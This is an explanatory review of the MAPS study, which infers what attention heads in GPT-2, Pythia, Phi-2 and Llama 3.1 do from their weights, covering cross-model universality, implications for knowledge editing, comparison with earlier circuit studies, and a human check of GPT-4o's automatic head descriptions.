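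They also measured how general each head is in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. For every token in the vocabulary, they identified the target the head favours most, then counted the distinct targets. A head that always wrote the same token would have one target. The count generally fell from early layers to late ones, with a slight rise at the end. Saliency scores, which measure how much a head's weights stretch each token's vector, were most uneven in the early layers, where heads acted strongly on a few tokens. Later heads seem to act on a wider range of inputs and write a narrower range of outputs.

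Many heads pass the threshold for relations in more than one of the four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation). Among heads that pass for at least one relation, counting suppression, the share that pass in more than one category is 38% in GPT-2 xl, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in each of the Pythia models and 11% in each of the Llama 3.1 models. Elhelo and Geva say this share falls as model size increases, with the smaller Llama as an exception.

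A difference between model families would explain the numbers at least as well. Llama 3.1 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, but the share is the same in both, and the two Pythia models have the same share as each other. The number of relations tested also differed, with 18 for GPT-2 xl and Phi-2, 15 for Pythia and 19 for Llama. Testing fewer relations gives a head fewer chances to land in two categories, which could explain some of the gap between GPT-2 xl and Pythia. But it can't explain why Llama has the lowest share, since Llama was tested on the most relations.

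Llama 3.1 also differs from the other models in that its heads come in groups that share one value matrix, which extracts information from a token's vector. Multiplying this matrix by an output matrix, which turns the extracted information into the head's output, gives W_VO, the matrix that determines what a head writes. All the heads in a group therefore extract the same information, and Elhelo and Geva found that they often implement the same relations. Sometimes one head raises the target's score and another in its group lowers, or suppresses, it. Suppression is common in all six models, where between 20% and 36% of the classified heads suppress the target of at least one relation.

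### Do different models learn the same functions?

The universality hypothesis holds that different neural networks learn similar features and circuits. Elhelo and Geva trace it to a 2015 paper by Yixuan Li and colleagues. They cite as evidence that the best head for a given relation scores about as high in one model as in another, and illustrate this with several relations in four models. The top scores in their full results, which cover five models, are more mixed.

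| Relation | GPT-2 xl | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Name copying | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Word to first letter | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Capitals fit the claim well except in Llama 3.1 8B. First letters don't fit it, since the best head in GPT-2 xl gets about a third of the words right and the best head in Llama 3.1 70B gets nearly all. The number of heads that pass the threshold for capitals also varies, with 60 in GPT-2 xl and 5 in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these differences may come from the word lists and the value of k, which vary by model family.

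The survey supports a modest version of the hypothesis. Models from four developers all have heads that copy names and heads that link countries to capitals, although nobody designed them to. Gould and colleagues had shown something similar for successor heads, and MAPS extends the finding to many more operations. But all six models are transformers trained mostly on English text, so their shared design and similar data could explain much of the resemblance. The survey also doesn't test whether the models combine these heads into similar circuits.

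### Why spread-out functions matter for editing

Elhelo and Geva found that heads implement a relation to widely varying degrees, rather than a few heads scoring high and the rest not implementing it at all. They note that this has implications for research on locating and editing a model's knowledge.

If a country moved its capital, an engineer might want to edit Pythia 12B to name the new city. The model has 31 heads that pass the threshold for the country-to-capital relation, and if the engineer changed only the strongest one, the others might keep raising the old capital's score. It is hard to say how many heads would need changing, because a head that barely passes may contain nothing about this country. MLP layers, which MAPS doesn't cover, may also hold the fact. Changing a head that serves other relations could damage those too. Elhelo and Geva didn't try any edits, so their survey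 gives reason to expect these problems but doesn't measure them.

Single heads may not be the right unit to study. When Bushnaq and colleagues broke a small model's weights into simple parts, they found that none of the parts in the attention layers sat entirely within one head. They looked mainly at the query and key weights, but the value and output weights seemed similar. They regard this as weak evidence, because a part can have weights in several heads without doing useful work in all of them.

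### Comparison with earlier circuit studies

GPT-2 small is useful for checking MAPS because researchers have studied its heads closely. The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in 2023 includes three "name movers", which copy the right name into the answer, and two heads that suppress names. Elhelo and Geva found that all three name movers pass the threshold for name copying and that both suppressing heads pass the threshold for the suppressive version.

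MAPS labels 24 of the model's 144 heads as name copiers, including all three name movers. A random choice of 24 heads would include all three only about once in 240 tries. The match is not fully independent evidence, though, because Wang and colleagues had used a similar analysis of weights to check what the name movers do.

Wang and colleagues had already labelled six of the other 21 name copiers as backups, which they found by removing the main heads and seeing what changed. MAPS identified these six as name copiers without running the model. It missed two other backups, one for the name movers and one for the heads that suppress names.

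That leaves 15 name copiers with no earlier label. Elhelo and Geva report 25 newly discovered heads in GPT-2 small in the main text, but their appendix accounts for only the 21, including the six backups. The remaining four may be heads that suppress names.

Earlier work left some heads unlabelled, as one might expect. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their behaviour differs from what token types and co-occurrence alone would predict. Several heads near the top of the ranking had not been described before, and three of the top 20 still have no description. Wang and colleagues were also looking for heads that mattered in one task, so they could have missed a name copier that mattered only in others.

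In GPT-2 medium, Jack Merullo and colleagues (2024) identified "mover" heads, which copy names in one task and colours in another, and "capital" heads, which supply a country's capital. MAPS recovered both groups. Elhelo and Geva left out five heads labelled as movers in a diagram in the earlier paper, because they could find no explanation for the label. They also found 31 more name copiers and 15 more capital heads. They report a total of 46 new heads, which would count any head in both groups twice.

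MAPS also classifies many of the mover heads in GPT-2 medium as mapping countries to their capitals, countries to their languages, and years to the next year. Elhelo and Geva take this as evidence that one head can have several functions. But a head that only copies could also be classified under capitals and languages if the vectors for those tokens are similar to the country's. This would inflate the share of heads in several categories. MAPS doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities.

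### Automatic descriptions

A fixed list of relations leaves most heads unexplained, including about four-fifths of those in GPT-2 xl. To describe heads without such a list, Elhelo and Geva gave GPT-4o the mappings for each head's 30 most salient tokens. They asked it to briefly describe the input tokens and the clearest pattern in the mappings, or to answer "Unclear" if there was no pattern.

Elhelo and Geva did this for all 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, and GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of them. The rate was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers, compared with 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. These rates may be slightly too low because of how they filtered the answers. GPT-4o sometimes wrote a sentence explaining that it found no pattern, so they counted any answer containing the letters "clear" as a failure, which could exclude some answers that described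 a real pattern.

One head in Pythia 6.9B maps periods of time to longer ones, and GPT-4o described it that way. Its top targets for "week" are forms of "month", followed by "season". For "month" they are forms of "year", and for "years" they include "decade" and "century". None of the 20 relations covers this operation, so it could not have been found from relation scores alone. Not every target fits this pattern, since those for "overnight" include the fragment "acci" as well as "week" and "month".

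Of the patterns identified in 107 heads, 38% were semantic, 36% were algorithmic, such as capitalising a word, and 26% were linguistic, such as completing "inhib" to "inhibition".

### The human check

GPT-4o can describe a pattern that isn't there, so Elhelo and Geva measured how often it did in a random sample of 272 heads, 138 from Pythia 6.9B and 134 from GPT-2 xl. Five graduate students, all fluent in English, read the mappings along with GPT-4o's answers. They were to count a pattern only if it appeared in at least 20 of the 30 mappings and either the operation was clear or the targets were closely related, which excluded themes that linked only the input tokens.

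For 80% of the heads, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed. In 87% of its errors, it described a pattern that the students couldn't see, so about 17% of the sample, or about 47 heads, had an unsupported description.

If the sample is representative and GPT-4o described 62% of it too, the full breakdown is roughly as follows.

| | GPT-4o described a pattern | GPT-4o found no pattern |
|---|---|---|
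| Students saw a pattern | 45% | 3% |
| Students saw no pattern | 17% | 35% |

So the 62% falls to about 45%, and about 28% of the descriptions are unsupported. The breakdown agrees with the paper's finding that GPT-4o described a pattern for 95% of the heads where the students saw one. GPT-4o was much less reliable on heads with no visible pattern, describing one for about a third of them.

Its overall accuracy is still well above the roughly 53% it would have scored by always answering "Unclear". Where both GPT-4o and the students saw a pattern, the students rated fewer than 2% of the descriptions as poor. A researcher could reasonably use the descriptions to choose heads to study more closely, but shouldn't rely on any one of them without looking at the mappings.

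The 17% could be too high because GPT-4o's prompt didn't mention the 20-mapping minimum, and some of the unsupported descriptions may be of real patterns in 10 or 15 mappings. It could also be too low, since the students could see GPT-4o's description, which may have led them to find patterns they would otherwise have missed. Elhelo and Geva don't report how often the students agreed with one another.

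The students also judged only whether a description fitted the list of tokens. The comparisons with running models and the removal experiments covered only the predefined relations, so there is no direct evidence that a head described as extending periods of time does so when the model reads a sentence. Elhelo and Geva suggest reducing false descriptions by, for example, comparing several answers for the same head or having a strong language model check the description against the mappings.

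### Later work and the aim of a complete map

No published study appears to have repeated, extended or criticised MAPS by name. The clearest later mention is a citation in the 2026 ROTATE paper, which Geva co-authored, so it isn't an outside assessment. The broader technique of reading a model's internal vectors through its vocabulary is well established. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists it as one of six main ways to locate the components behind a behaviour.

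Elhelo and Geva set out to produce "a comprehensive mapping" of the operations that heads implement. MAPS examines every head, but people saw no pattern in about half of the heads in the human study. It also treats heads one at a time. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Wang (2026) used weights to chart which components can pass information to which others. The heads fell into groups, and removing one group reduced a model's ability to copy from earlier text by 94.7%. The chart shows connections that MAPS leaves out, but it doesn't label what each head does.

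Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Anthropic's team long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the team wants tools that inspect a model's internal activity as it runs. A map made from weights can't show that activity by itself, because the weights are the same in every conversation. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025).

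In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis about neurons, whereas MAPS studies attention heads. The heads that the students couldn't interpret may still have understandable functions that token pairs can't express.
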